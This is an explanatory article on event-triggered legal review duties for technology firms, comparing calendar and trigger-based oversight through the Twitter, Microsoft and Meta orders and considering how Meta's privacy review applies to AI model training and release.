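# Event-triggered review obligations: notice and review before a technology firm changes its product

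## What an event-triggered review obligation is

An event-triggered review obligation is a legal duty to examine a product, disclose something about it or warn an outsider about it. The duty starts when a company does a particular thing, such as launching a product, opening a public test or buying a rival. Lawyers call this act the trigger. Courts and regulators place such duties on technology companies, usually to settle a case or as a condition of allowing a merger. The more familiar arrangement is calendar review, in which someone inspects the company at fixed intervals, regardless of what it has released.

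Twitter, now X Corp., has been subject to both since 26 May 2022, when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, issued an order over the company's alleged use of account-security data to target advertising. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Twitter must hire an outside assessor to judge its privacy and security programme. The first report covered 365 days. Each later one covers two years, and the assessor has 60 days after the period closes to finish it. If Twitter launches a feature in the first week of a two-year period, it may therefore be about 26 months before a finished report takes that feature into account. The first report went to the FTC automatically, but later ones stay in the company's files unless the agency asks for them.

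AI developers release products much faster than that. The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many tests of AI models into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data as of 1 September 2026, 14 models set new records between 20 June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 9 June 2026 (Claude Fable 5), an average of one every 55 days. The shortest gap was 16 days. An assessor works for one company at a time, so the fairer comparison is with a single developer, and OpenAI produced ten of the 14. A reviewer who visited OpenAI only at the start and end of those two years would have found, on the second visit, ten record-setting models already on the market.

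Some of those records were set by small margins. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, well within the index's margin of error, and Epoch AI concedes that several models would have led for longer if only statistically significant gains counted. Even so, the lead has been changing hands faster. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, so a yearly review would roughly have kept up. The 17 models that led between February 2024 and June 2026 did so for a median of about seven weeks.

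### The legal instruments

Consent orders are one of four kinds of legal instrument that commonly carry such duties. A consent order is a settlement with a regulator that binds the company like an order, with penalties for breach. Twitter accepted one in 2022, giving up its right to appeal without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations. Facebook settled with the FTC in 2012, and the agency later concluded that the company had broken the terms. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in civil penalties and accept a stricter order lasting twenty years (Kelley Drye, 2019).

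The orders the FTC issues itself last twenty years by default, while its federal court orders have no end date by default, according to Kelley Drye's *Rethinking FTC Order Duration*, which summarises the firm's comment to the agency in favour of a ten-year default. The firm advises companies on FTC matters, so it is an interested party when it complains about the burden. But it makes a fair point that long orders can lock companies into outdated procedures. That point applies with some force to triggers, because whoever drafted Twitter's order in 2022 had to describe events that would still make sense in 2042. If the government sues over a breach, the twenty years start again. The FTC can also end an order early, and X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* asks it to do so. The FTC (2026) opened the request to public comment in June.

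An antitrust final judgment is the decree that ends a competition case, either after a trial or on terms the parties agreed to. The judge can punish a breach as contempt of court. Many of the duties in such a decree are timed from the date of the decree. For example, Mondaq's *FTC Updates (August 17-21, 24-28)* (2026) reported that when the FTC and five states settled with the property sites Zillow and Redfin in August 2026, Redfin had to relaunch its rental-listings business within six months, under an order that lasts ten years. A court can also tie a duty to the company's future releases, as the judgment against Microsoft did with test versions of Windows.

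A merger condition is a promise that a regulator obtains in return for letting a deal proceed. The company need not have broken any law, because the condition addresses what the merged firm might do. In 2026 the quantum-computing company IonQ agreed to buy the chip manufacturer SkyWater for $1.8 billion, and FTC staff negotiated a draft consent order with the two companies. Mondaq's *The FTC's Two-Commissioner Deadlock's Impact On Antitrust Policy* (2026) lists its terms, including a ban on discriminating against SkyWater's other customers, a compliance monitor and a duty to give notice of future acquisitions. The notice duty was event-triggered because it would have applied only if IonQ tried to buy something else.

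The fourth instrument, the deferred prosecution agreement, comes from criminal law. Prosecutors file charges against a company and then suspend them on conditions. If the company meets the conditions for the agreed term, prosecutors drop the case; if it does not, they can take it to trial. A company that breaches a review duty in the agreement therefore risks being tried on the original charges.

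Any of these instruments can provide for a monitor, an outside person or firm that checks a company's compliance and reports to a court or agency. The FTC's version is the assessor, an independent professional whom the company hires and the FTC approves. A reviewer chosen by the company has a reason to be lenient, and Twitter's order contains some protection against this. An FTC official can reject the company's candidate, findings may not rest mainly on management's assertions, and the assessor may not withhold documents from the agency on grounds of confidentiality.

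### The seven parts of a trigger clause

The drafter of a trigger clause must decide seven things, whatever the instrument. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which requires companies to report large mergers to the US government before completing them, is a convenient model because it settles all seven, although it is a general law and not an order against one company.

1. The event. Under the Act it is a planned deal above a certain size.
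2. Who must be told. The companies notify both the FTC and the Justice Department.
3. What the company must file. Here it is a form describing the deal, together with some of the companies' own internal papers about it.
4. The length of the review window, meaning the days an outside reviewer has between notice and the permitted change. For most mergers this is 30 days. If the agency demands more documents, in what lawyers call a second request, the companies must wait until 30 days after they have supplied them. Other clauses reach a similar result by tolling, which means stopping the clock until missing information arrives.
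5. Who reviews. One of the two agencies takes the case, and its staff do the work.
6. What the reviewer may do. The agencies can negotiate conditions or ask a court to block the merger. They cannot forbid it on their own authority.
7. What happens if the window ends in silence. The companies may go ahead.

The choice of event largely determines how much work the clause creates. Epoch AI's table lists 31 OpenAI models released on 20 separate days between June 2024 and June 2026, and ten of the models set records. A clause triggered by every new model would have fired 31 times, and one that counted same-day launches as a single event would have fired 20 times. Setting a record would make a poor legal trigger, although it might seem to single out the ten models that matter most. Epoch AI calculates a model's score from results that mostly arrive after release, and it revises old scores as new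 tests come in, so a company could hardly give 30 days' notice of a record it had not yet set. A usable event is one that the company can foresee and the reviewer can later verify.

The rule on silence determines whether a firm can go ahead when its reviewer fails to act, which can happen when an agency loses members or a monitor falls behind. IonQ's purchase of SkyWater shows the rule's effect. By July 2026 the FTC had only two sitting members. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wanted to approve the negotiated conditions, but the other commissioner, Mark Meador, saw too little evidence of harm to competition to justify any. Their 1–1 vote left the agency unable to act, so it withdrew its second request, and the deal closed on 1 August with no monitor and no duty to give notice of later acquisitions. If the merger had required the FTC's positive consent, the same tied vote would have stopped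 it.

### Four strengths of clause

Trigger clauses differ most in how much power they give to someone outside the company. Suppose the maker of a navigation app, already subject to an order, wants to start storing its users' location histories. The order could deal with this in four ways, from weakest to strongest.

| Strength | Invented clause | Who can hold up the launch |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own review before launch | "Before storing location histories, the company must assess the privacy risks in writing and keep the assessment." | Only the company |
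| Disclosure to outsiders by a deadline | "The company must send the monitor a description of the feature by the day it opens a public test." | Nobody, under this clause |
| Notice followed by a waiting period | "The company must notify the agency 30 days before launch and may launch on day 31 unless a court forbids it." | A court, if the agency asks in time |
| Prior approval | "The company may not launch the feature until the agency agrees in writing." | The agency, by refusing or by not answering |

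The orders against Facebook and Twitter require each company to conduct its own review before introducing a new or modified product, and skipping the review is itself a breach. Kelley Drye judged in 2019 that this sort of duty slows Facebook down and makes it deliberate without preventing it from doing anything. That seems right, but the duty also produces a dated document setting out the risks the company knew about, which an investigator can request after something has gone wrong.

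Disclosure informs an outsider of the change but gives no right to delay it, so its usefulness depends almost entirely on the deadline. A description that arrives on launch day is useful mainly as a record, but one that arrives three months earlier gives a monitor time to object and a rival time to adapt its product or complain to the court.

Notice with a waiting period and prior approval can look alike to the company, because both keep a finished product from being released, but they differ in who has to act. During a waiting period, the agency must find a reason to object and go to court before the period ends. Under prior approval, the company must persuade the agency, and an understaffed agency can delay a harmless feature indefinitely. To prevent such delays, drafters sometimes count approval as given after, say, 60 days without an answer, which in effect turns the clause into a waiting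 period.

A weaker review obligation can be more burdensome than a stronger one. A company that must write an assessment for every small modification may spend more on compliance than one that needs approval for a single large change every few years. Twitter's order limits this burden by requiring a full written report only when a change poses a material risk to users' data. For other changes, a short note explaining why there is no material risk is enough.

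### Triggers alongside the calendar

Event triggers usually supplement calendar review. Under the order, Twitter must assess the risks to its users' data and test its safeguards at least once a year, and undergo the assessor's inspection every two years, in addition to the review before each new product. Some of the order's triggers are events that the company does not choose. For example, Twitter must report a data breach affecting 250 or more users to the FTC within 30 days of discovering it.

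Calendar review catches things that no trigger would, such as the departure of experienced staff, new methods of attack, and small edits that are each too minor to count as a modification but can add up to a different product. The company also has considerable control over its own triggers, since it decides what to call a launch and what to pass off as an update, and a carelessly drafted trigger invites it to use that control. A fixed date is much harder to avoid, but the expense recurs whether or not anything has changed, while a company that releases nothing new has no obligation under a product trigger.

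The two kinds of review also check each other. Twitter's assessor has to judge how well the whole programme works, including the pre-launch reviews, and must identify the documents, samples and interviews behind each conclusion. If Twitter launched a feature without reviewing it, the assessor would be the outsider most likely to notice, though possibly not until two years later.

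## The Microsoft judgment: disclosure tied to Windows test releases

In November 2002 a US court ordered Microsoft to publish certain technical information about each new version of Windows by a deadline tied to the company's own test releases. The order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002), settled the antitrust case that the government had brought in 1998. Microsoft, the Justice Department and nine states agreed to its terms, without any admission by Microsoft. A trial judge had earlier ordered the company to be broken up. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in PC operating systems but threw out the order, and the government stopped seeking a break-up.

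Timing had been part of Microsoft's offence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2001), which explained the settlement to the court, Microsoft asked Netscape in June 1995 to stop turning its web browser into a platform on which other programs could run. Netscape refused. Microsoft then held back technical information about Windows 95 that it routinely gave to other software firms, and the delay of some months made Netscape miss most of that year's holiday season. A rule that only required Microsoft to publish the information by the day Windows went on sale would not have helped Netscape much.

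### What Microsoft had to publish

An interface, or API (application programming interface), is the defined way for one program to use the functions of another. A word processor, for example, can call a Windows interface to draw letters on a screen instead of using its own code. Middleware is software that runs on top of an operating system and offers interfaces of its own, so that other programs can run on it. Two examples were Netscape's browser and Java, Sun Microsystems' system for writing programs that run on many kinds of computer. Microsoft worried about both because programs written for them would no longer depend on Windows, giving users less reason to buy it.

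Section III.D of the judgment required Microsoft to publish the interfaces through which its own middleware called on Windows. If Internet Explorer could use a Windows feature, the makers of rival browsers had to be able to find out how. Microsoft had to publish the interfaces through the Microsoft Developer Network, its information and subscription service for programmers, or something similar. Software firms, hardware firms, PC manufacturers and internet companies could use the information, but only to make their products work with Windows. Microsoft could withhold details that would compromise the security of a particular installation, such as its encryption keys.

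In its *Public Comments on the Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2002), the U.S. Department of Justice answered members of the public who wanted Microsoft to publish every Windows interface. Windows consists of blocks of code that connect to one another through interfaces, so publishing every interface would mean publishing most of the source code. Even documenting the ones used by the clock and the solitaire game would cost Microsoft a lot and do little for competition. Microsoft also had its own reason to publish most interfaces, since programs written for Windows made Windows more valuable. Section III.D covered the cases in which Microsoft had more to gain from secrecy. That limit seems sensible, but it made Microsoft's disclosure duty depend heavily on what counted as its middleware.

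The definition covered only software that Microsoft distributed separately from Windows. A new release counted only if it was a major version, meaning one numbered with a whole number or a single digit after the decimal point. Version 7.0 of a browser would qualify, but version 7.01 would not. Commenters feared that Microsoft would call its browser a part of Windows and publish nothing. The department replied that the label did not matter as long as Microsoft also distributed the browser separately, as it did with Internet Explorer 6. But Microsoft still decided what to distribute separately and how to number it. The judgment also gave Microsoft "sole discretion" to determine which code made up Windows.

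### The two deadlines

A beta is a test version that a company gives to outsiders before the product goes on sale. A release candidate is a later version that the company expects to sell unless testers find a serious fault. The judgment used these stages to set two deadlines.

For a new major version of its middleware, Microsoft had to publish the interfaces no later than the last major beta. For a new version of Windows, it had to publish them in a "Timely Manner", which the parties defined as the time when Microsoft first released a beta that was available through an MSDN subscription or distributed in at least 150,000 copies. Because the Windows deadline fell near the start of public testing and the middleware deadline near its end, a browser maker could expect much more notice of a new Windows than of a new Internet Explorer.

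The November 2001 draft of the Windows definition referred to 150,000 beta *testers*, a figure the parties took from the approximate number of MSDN subscribers. Some commenters objected that Microsoft might have sent out 150,000 copies of earlier betas without having that many testers, so the threshold might never be met. Others pointed out that Microsoft could avoid the threshold by testing with fewer people. In February 2002 the parties changed "testers" to "copies" and added distribution through MSDN as a second trigger. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum Regarding Modifications Contained in Second Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2002), the second trigger meant that the duty would still arise if the number of subscribers fell substantially.

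The new wording narrowed the gap but did not close it. If Microsoft had kept its betas off MSDN and under 150,000 copies, the defined moment would not have arrived before Windows went on sale. The first round of disclosure had a fixed deadline. It was triggered by the release of the first service pack (a bundle of updates) for Windows XP or 12 months after the parties submitted the settlement, whichever came first, so Microsoft could not put it off beyond 12 months by delaying the service pack. A similar deadline for later versions, say 180 days before general sale, would have removed the incentive to avoid a large beta.

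Microsoft had strong commercial reasons to run a large beta anyway, because a new version of Windows is not much use to customers until other companies' programs and devices work with it. This incentive probably protected the clause better than its wording did. Several states that had refused to settle proposed their own definition of "Timely Manner" at a separate trial over the remedy. Microsoft argued that their definition would stifle its ability to innovate in Windows.

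### The seven-month cut-off, worked through for Vista

Section III.H required Microsoft to let users and PC manufacturers hide its browser, media player, email program and similar products in Windows, and make a rival product the default. For each new version of Windows, the duty covered the Microsoft middleware products that existed seven months before the last beta preceding the first release candidate. The U.S. Department of Justice said in 2001 that the interval was meant to give Microsoft time to change its products.

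Windows Vista was the first version of Windows launched after the judgment took effect. Its timeline is below, with Beta 2 counted as the last beta.

| Date | Step | Significance under the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | Beta 1, which Microsoft offered to MSDN subscribers | Interface disclosure fell due |
| October 2005 | Seven months before Beta 2 | Cut-off for the Microsoft products that III.H covered |
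| May 2006 | Beta 2 | Starting point for counting back seven months |
| September 2006 | Release Candidate 1 | End of the beta stage |
| January 2007 | General sale | No further step required |

By this calculation, rivals had about 18 months between the disclosure deadline and general sale, and the cut-off fell about 15 months before sale. If a later test version counted as a beta, the cut-off would move forward by the same interval. For instance, a test version in August 2006 would put the cut-off in January 2006.

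The cut-off applied to Microsoft's products, so it did not exclude rivals that arrived later. If a small firm had launched a new browser in January 2006, three months after the cut-off, it could still have read the published interfaces, and PC manufacturers could still have installed the browser and displayed its icon without breaking their licences. Internet Explorer existed well before October 2005, so Vista had to let users replace it as the default. However, the rights under III.H belonged only to products with at least one million copies distributed in the United States within the previous year, a separate threshold that few new browsers would have met by the time Vista went on sale.

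The date mattered if the latecomer was Microsoft. Had Microsoft introduced a new kind of middleware in January 2006 and built it into Vista, III.H would not have required it to offer a rival as the default in that version. The next version of Windows did not go on sale until October 2009, so the exemption would have lasted nearly three years. That could have been worth a lot in a market where the first widely installed product tends to keep its users.

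### What the testers found

A Technical Committee of three software experts monitored Microsoft's compliance. Microsoft chose one member, the government side chose another, and those two chose the third. The members could read Windows source code and interview Microsoft's staff, and they had a permanent office on the company's campus. They reported to the government side every six months, and immediately if they suspected a breach. They could also test software at any stage without waiting for the next report. The 2025 judgment against Google also uses a technical committee.

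The *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments*, which the U.S. Department of Justice, the states and Microsoft filed in June 2007, describes the Vista testing. The committee and Microsoft had put off fixing some known faults in Windows XP to concentrate on making Vista comply. Five months after Vista went on sale, the committee was still testing the final version, along with Internet Explorer 7 and Windows Media Player 11, for remaining problems. It had found faults that it wanted corrected before the middleware provisions expired in November.

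Publishing the interfaces would not have been enough on its own, because some of the trouble lay with the rivals' own software. A program had to register itself correctly to become a default in Vista, and the committee wrote tools to help software firms do this. After a series of meetings, the committee saw a marked improvement, and some firms copied code from its tools into their products.

The reviewers found no hidden interfaces, which had been the original worry. An expert witness in an Iowa class action had alleged that Microsoft was failing to disclose interfaces covered by Section III.D. The committee and the government lawyers studied his material, met him, and concluded that there was no evidence of a breach at that time. The government side had some interest in showing that its settlement was working, but it also had access to the source code and offered to look at further evidence.

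Microsoft also let the committee inspect some changes before releasing them to the public. In 2007 it agreed to alter Windows XP, to give the committee the altered code that summer, and to keep those changes in the final release of Service Pack 3. Without the last promise, a company could show its reviewer one version and release another.

### Google's complaint about desktop search

Vista came with "Instant Search", Microsoft's name for a fast search tool for the files on a user's computer. Google, which made a competing program, complained that Vista's search was a new Microsoft middleware product and that Microsoft therefore had to let users and PC manufacturers choose a rival as the default. Microsoft thought the complaint had no merit.

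The complaint reached the Justice Department after 21 November 2006, the date of the previous full status report, and the government side told Microsoft about it before the end of the year. By then Microsoft had finished Vista and was preparing it for general sale, and Beta 2 had been out for at least six months. The test releases had given rivals a chance to object to the search tool while Microsoft was still changing the product, but a rival had to notice the problem and complain in time, and this complaint came too late.

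Google's accusations became public in June 2007. Datamation's *Microsoft relents will make vista google friendly* reported Google's claim that Microsoft had "hard wired" its own search tool into Vista. On 19 June the parties told the court they had reached an agreement. Microsoft would let users and PC manufacturers select a default search program, which would open whenever Windows opened a new window for search results. The search boxes inside folder windows would still show Microsoft's results, but with a link to the chosen program. Microsoft would also tell customers that its search index gave way to other software, including rival search tools, when the computer was busy, and give other search companies technical advice on performance.

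The Justice Department and the states never settled whether the judgment covered desktop search in Windows Vista. The definition reached functions that Microsoft "first licensed, distributed or sold" after the judgment took effect. Earlier versions of Windows could already search files, but Vista indexed them by default, handled more file types and put search boxes throughout the system. The enforcers had been examining the product for months but could not agree on whether these changes made search a new function or an improved old one. Any trigger that depends on the word "new" will run into this problem.

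Google said the parties had only "vaguely described" the changes and asked the court to extend the government's oversight, Rugaber reported for the Associated Press. Google was concerned because Microsoft expected to have Service Pack 1, which would contain the changes, ready in beta form by the end of 2007, but the middleware provisions were due to expire on 12 November. The search change might well have reached users after the duty that required it had lapsed.

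The work went faster than that. By the end of August Microsoft had submitted a test version, and the Justice Department's preliminary tests showed that the new search settings worked as intended, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Antitrust Compliance on Track* (2007). Service Pack 1 reached the general public in March 2008. The agreement had come between five and a half and seven months after the complaint, and the general release came nine months after the agreement. In all, about 15 months passed between the complaint and a change in the product people were using, and Vista had been on general sale for more than 13 of them.

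### Late documentation and the extensions

Section III.E required Microsoft to license its communications protocols to other companies so that rival servers could work with Windows as well as Microsoft's own servers did. These protocols are the rules that a Windows PC and a server follow when they exchange information. The duty started on a fixed date, nine months after the parties submitted the settlement in November 2001, and then covered any protocol that Microsoft added to Windows.

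Microsoft offered the licences, but the accompanying technical documents were so poor that it had to rewrite them. By June 2007 about 350 employees and contractors were working on the rewrite, some of whom also worked on a parallel programme in Europe. Microsoft planned 201 documents in six batches. At the end of May the old documents still had 445 unresolved faults and the rewritten ones had 182. The figures were falling, and the Justice Department called the quality of the new documents encouraging, but it would not draw a final conclusion until the committee had done much more testing.

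The schedule had already slipped by almost two months. An internal audit had found protocols missing from the plan, so Microsoft added 29 documents. It had overlooked some of these protocols, and others were additions to a server version of Windows that it had not yet released. Omissions of the second kind are likely whenever disclosure happens before a product is finished, because engineers keep changing it. Section III.D had a similar weakness, since its deadline for Windows was the first large beta and it set no separate date for interfaces added later, though in 2001 the U.S. Department of Justice described the duty as continuing.

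In response to the missing protocols, the committee hired one consulting firm to examine the audit and another to develop ways of searching the Windows source code for protocols the audit had missed. Licensees already paid no royalties until the government side judged the documents "substantially complete". Microsoft now agreed that if the finished set failed that test, the royalty-free period would run for another three years. This gave the company a financial reason to write usable documents, which a publication deadline alone would not have done.

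It is harder to say how much the delay harmed competition. In June 2007, 29 companies held royalty-bearing licences and 13 had shipped products. California surveyed the licensees for its group of states and found that, among those without a product on the market, some had only just signed, some had wanted the documents for research, and some had decided there was no business case. Poor documents may also have deterred some companies from applying, and the survey would have missed them.

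The delays kept the case going after the rest of the judgment was due to end. The U.S. Department of Justice and Microsoft jointly asked the court to revise the expiry clause so that some provisions would last longer, while Sections III.D and III.H would still lapse in November 2007. The states that had settled and those that had gone to trial planned parallel motions to extend their own judgments. Further extensions continued the supervision until May 2011, three and a half years past the original date. Supervision was therefore still in place when Windows 7 launched in October 2009. The parties reported to the court for a conference that December in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2009).

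### A visible trigger and a weak brake

One advantage of a large beta as a trigger is that it is public. Microsoft could hardly have denied releasing a test version that it had sent to 150,000 people or offered to its subscribers, and a court could easily have established the date. Whether a risk is "material" or a product is "new" is much easier to dispute. The company also knows in advance when it will release the beta, so it can prepare the documents in time.

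But the judgment set no minimum time between the first large beta and general sale, so Microsoft controlled how much notice outsiders got. Vista's 18 months reflected Microsoft's development schedule. Under the same clause, a company that moved from beta to sale in eight weeks would give outsiders eight weeks' notice. Notice for middleware could be very short, because the period started only at the last major beta.

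Section III.D also required only disclosure by a deadline, so nobody could use it to hold up a release. The committee could investigate and recommend, but it could not enforce. The government side could go to court, and the judge could have issued an order to prevent a breach, possibly including one that affected a launch. Before enforcing Sections III.C, III.D, III.E or III.H, however, the government side had to give Microsoft a reasonable opportunity to fix the violation. A later correction was no defence to a knowing, wilful or systematic violation, but an honest dispute about a definition usually ended in a negotiated fix.

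The rules of evidence weakened this check further. The parties could not use the committee's findings in an enforcement hearing, and its members could not testify, even though they knew the most about a suspected breach. The government lawyers would have had to prove the case again from other sources. These restrictions presumably made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk to the committee. When the missing protocols were discovered in 2007, the government side negotiated an exception so that the committee could testify about its review of Microsoft's audit.

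## Facebook's 2020 order: privacy review before every new or modified product

The FTC's April 2020 order against Facebook, now Meta, requires the company to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before introducing it and to record its decisions. Outsiders usually see that record only after the launch, whereas the Microsoft judgment required Microsoft to tell outsiders about product changes before general sale. The Facebook order still binds Meta.

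### Two settlements

The dispute began with the data that Facebook shared with other companies. The FTC accused Facebook of disregarding its users' privacy settings, and they settled in 2011. The resulting 2012 order required Facebook to run a privacy programme, make certain disclosures to users and employ an independent auditor, as Randolph (2025) explained in the appeals court case *United States v. Facebook, Inc*.

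In July 2019 the government sued Facebook for breaking that order. It alleged that the company had misled users about how much control they had over their data, misrepresented what it made available to third parties, and failed to maintain a programme reasonably designed to address privacy risks. The claims stemmed from the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy and other outsiders gained access to users' data, according to MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*.

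By then Facebook had been subject to the programme and auditor requirements for about seven years, so repeating them would probably have achieved little. The 2020 order was more specific about new products. In a letter published in 2023 by EPIC, a privacy organisation, advocacy groups described the order's review of new and modified products as more expansive than before and intended to reduce risks before launch.

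The settlement consisted of a five-page court order, which imposed the $5 billion penalty and required Facebook to agree to a new FTC order, and the new FTC order, which was attached. Judge Timothy Kelly approved the settlement on 23 April 2020, and the FTC issued its order four days later over the dissents of Commissioners Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter. Years later, Meta and the FTC were still arguing about whether the attachment was the court's order or the agency's.

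### The review before launch

Under Part VII.E.2 of the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), the review obligation applies to any new or modified product, service or practice in which Meta collects, uses or shares "Covered Information". This includes names, email addresses, photos, IP addresses, payment details, biometric data, street-level locations and anything that users have restricted through their privacy settings.

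Before implementing the change, Meta must assess the risks to that information, the safeguards already in place, and whether users will receive adequate notice and, where necessary, a chance to consent. It must also document what the product is, which safeguards it is adding, and what the reviewers decided, such as approval, conditional approval or rejection.

The order sets no minimum size for a change that triggers review. Read literally, it requires a review even for a new button that sends one more piece of personal data to Meta's servers. The order defines 18 terms, but not "product", "modified" or "practice". The broad wording gives Meta less room to avoid the trigger than Microsoft had with its version numbers and test copies, but it also creates a great deal of paperwork. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell whether a change had triggered a review, because a company can change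 how it uses data without any visible sign.

The order largely lets Meta decide how to conduct the review. It sets no minimum number of days and does not specify who must do the work or whether software may do part of it. Meta does not have to abandon a product because the review found risks, but it must maintain safeguards that control the material risks it has identified, taking into account how much information is at stake, how sensitive it is and how likely harm would be. Meta therefore could not lawfully launch a product after recording a serious risk and doing nothing about it.

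The order also requires users' consent for a few kinds of change. Before Meta shares a user's restricted information with a third party in a way that materially exceeds the user's settings, it must explain this prominently and obtain the user's express consent. A similar rule applies before it uses someone's facial recognition template (data used to predict whether that person appears in an image) in a materially different way. A user who refuses can keep their data out of the new feature but cannot stop its launch.

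### Material risk and the Privacy Review Statement

If a change presents a material risk to personal information, Meta must also produce a fuller report, which the order calls a Privacy Review Statement. "Material risk" has no definition either, but the order gives five examples:

- a completely new product, service or practice that has never had a privacy review
- a material change in how Meta shares information with another company it owns
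- a modification that materially changes how Meta collects, uses or shares information
- anything directed at minors
- anything involving health, financial, biometric or similarly sensitive information

The first example covers even a fairly harmless product if it is new and handles personal information. The second and third again depend on whether a change is "material", which Meta is the first to judge.

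The Statement has five parts. Suppose Meta were adding a tool that edits users' photos on its servers and keeps copies of them. The Statement would have to describe:

1. The information that Meta will collect and how it will use, retain and share it, for example that it will keep each photo for 90 days.
2. The notice that users will receive and any way for them to consent, perhaps a screen that appears before the first upload.
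3. The risks. Some photos will show strangers' children, or a medical letter lying on a table.
4. The existing safeguards and any new ones needed. Meta may already restrict which employees can open stored photos, but it may need to build a delete button.
5. Any other known safeguards that Meta did not adopt, and its reason for rejecting each one. It might have considered editing the photos on the user's phone, and decided that this would be too slow.

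The fifth part is the most useful to an investigator because, if the photos later leaked, it would show that Meta had considered a safer design and why the company rejected it. But the duty covers only *known* alternatives, so a reviewer who never looks for a safer design has none to report.

The order also leaves a small gap in timing, because the phrase "prior to implementing" applies to the basic review and its record, while the paragraph on the Privacy Review Statement has no deadline of its own. That paragraph's reference to information that "will be collected" suggests that Meta should write the Statement beforehand, but a clearer clause would have required a finished Statement before launch.

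### When outsiders see the review

Every quarter, Meta's compliance officers must send a report to the chief executive and the assessor. The report summarises the quarter's Privacy Review Statements and discusses the material risks in them. One appendix contains the Statements in full, and another lists all the quarter's privacy decisions, including those about minor changes.

The deadlines depend on the quarterly meetings of the Independent Privacy Committee, a group of board members who are not Meta executives or employees. The assessor must receive the appendices at least 21 days before each meeting and the summary at least 14 days before. The following example assumes that Meta finished the Statement in the first days of January and launched the product on 5 January of a non-leap year.

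| Date | Step | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Meta launches the product | 0 |
| 31 March | The quarter ends | 85 |
| 24 April | Last day for the assessor to receive the Statement | 109 |
| 1 May | Last day for the assessor to receive the summary | 116 |
| 15 May | The committee meets; last day for Meta to certify its compliance to the FTC | 130 |

The delay depends on the dates. The assessor would receive the Statement for a product launched on 31 March by 24 April, 24 days later. If Meta had finished the Statement for the January launch in December, it would have gone into the previous quarter's report. With a committee meeting on 14 February, the assessor would then have received it by 24 January, 19 days after launch. If Meta finished a Statement in October for a product it released in March, the assessor would probably see it before the release. But the order does not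 guarantee this, and Meta controls when it finishes the Statement and when it releases the product.

When the assessor does receive a Statement, no review period begins, because the order gives the assessor no power to delay or withdraw a product. The assessor can raise the matter at the quarterly meeting, part of which Meta's managers do not attend. The directors on the committee have some protection if they pursue it. Shareholders can remove one of them for good-faith privacy work only with two-thirds of the votes, and a separate committee of independent directors controls who may join.

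The FTC automatically receives a quarterly certificate, signed by Mark Zuckerberg, as chief executive, and a compliance officer, that the privacy programme complies with the order in all material respects. It gets a copy of the quarterly report only on request. Zuckerberg does not have to read the Statements, because he may rely on the summaries, on statements by knowledgeable staff and on what he already knows.

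The FTC can still examine a product before launch if it knows what to ask about. Meta has 14 days to supply any information the agency requests about compliance, and the agency may interview employees who agree to it. So if a newspaper reported that Meta was planning a new feature, FTC staff could demand the privacy review. This order would not let them delay the feature while they read it.

### Two-year assessments and incident reports

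Part VIII also requires reviews on a fixed schedule. The assessor examined the privacy programme's first 180 days and then examines each two-year period until 2040. The assessor must finish each assessment within 60 days after the period ends, and Meta must send it to the FTC within ten days after that. Twitter, by contrast, sends its later assessments only on request.

If Meta put its programme in place on the last permitted day in October 2020, the current two-year period ends in April 2027. A product launched on 5 January 2026 would fall within the period covered by an assessment that the FTC receives around the start of July 2027, about 18 months after launch. The assessor does not have to discuss every product, and much of the assessment covers other things, such as staff training and the monitoring of app developers. But it must evaluate the pre-launch reviews as part of the programme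 and report separately on any safeguard that Meta changed during the period.

Meta may withhold legally privileged material from the assessor, but the assessor may not withhold anything from the FTC on grounds of privilege. A company could keep the most candid part of a review from the assessor by having its lawyers write it, although the order still entitles the assessor to the Privacy Review Statements.

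Part IX requires Meta to report incidents, which, unlike product changes, it does not choose. When Meta confirms that an outside party has obtained or misused the information of 500 or more users in violation of Meta's terms for such parties, it must report the incident to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days. It must then update the report every 30 days until it has finished investigating and fixed the problem. Twitter's threshold for reporting a breach is lower, at 250 users. Because Meta's definition requires a violation of its terms by an outside party, a fault in Meta's own code might expose data without counting as an incident.

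### What the review covers when the product is an AI model

Meta also develops frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The order does not mention AI, but its review requirement covers new or modified products and practices that use personal information, whatever the technology. Meta would have to do a review before training a model on users' photos or letting a chatbot read their messages, since either would be a new practice or product that uses Covered Information.

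The word "practice" may make the review due earlier. If the duty covered only products, it would start when Meta was about to release a model to the public. But training a model on users' posts is arguably a practice, and so is internal deployment (use of a model by its developer's staff) if the model processes users' data. On that reading, Meta would owe a review before training began, possibly months before it had anything to release. Some privacy safeguards are only practical at that stage, since it is far easier to leave a person's photos out of the training data than to remove their influence afterwards.

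The trigger does not depend on a model's capabilities. Suppose Meta replaced the model in an existing chatbot with a much more powerful one and handled users' data exactly as before. The modified chatbot would need a basic review, but the change would not fall under the order's example about material changes to the collection, use or sharing of data, so Meta could conclude that it needed no Privacy Review Statement. A small, weak model that processed medical records would need one.

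The review is also limited to privacy. Meta must assess risks to the "privacy, confidentiality, and Integrity" of personal information, and the order defines integrity as protection against unauthorised destruction, corruption or falsification. A reviewer would have to ask whether a chatbot could repeat one user's messages to another, but not whether it could help someone write malicious software or might behave unpredictably when working on its own. The same procedure, with its written assessment of each risk and list of rejected safeguards, could be applied to those other risks.

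### What the first assessment found

There is little public evidence of how the reviews work in practice. In May 2023 the FTC announced that the assessor had found "several gaps and weaknesses" in Meta's privacy programme. The advocacy groups behind the letter that EPIC published wrote that the assessor, Protiviti, had described widespread violations of the programme requirement, although they acknowledged not knowing the full extent. The FTC redacted the public copy of its accusations, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how many of the weaknesses concerned the pre-launch reviews and how serious they were.

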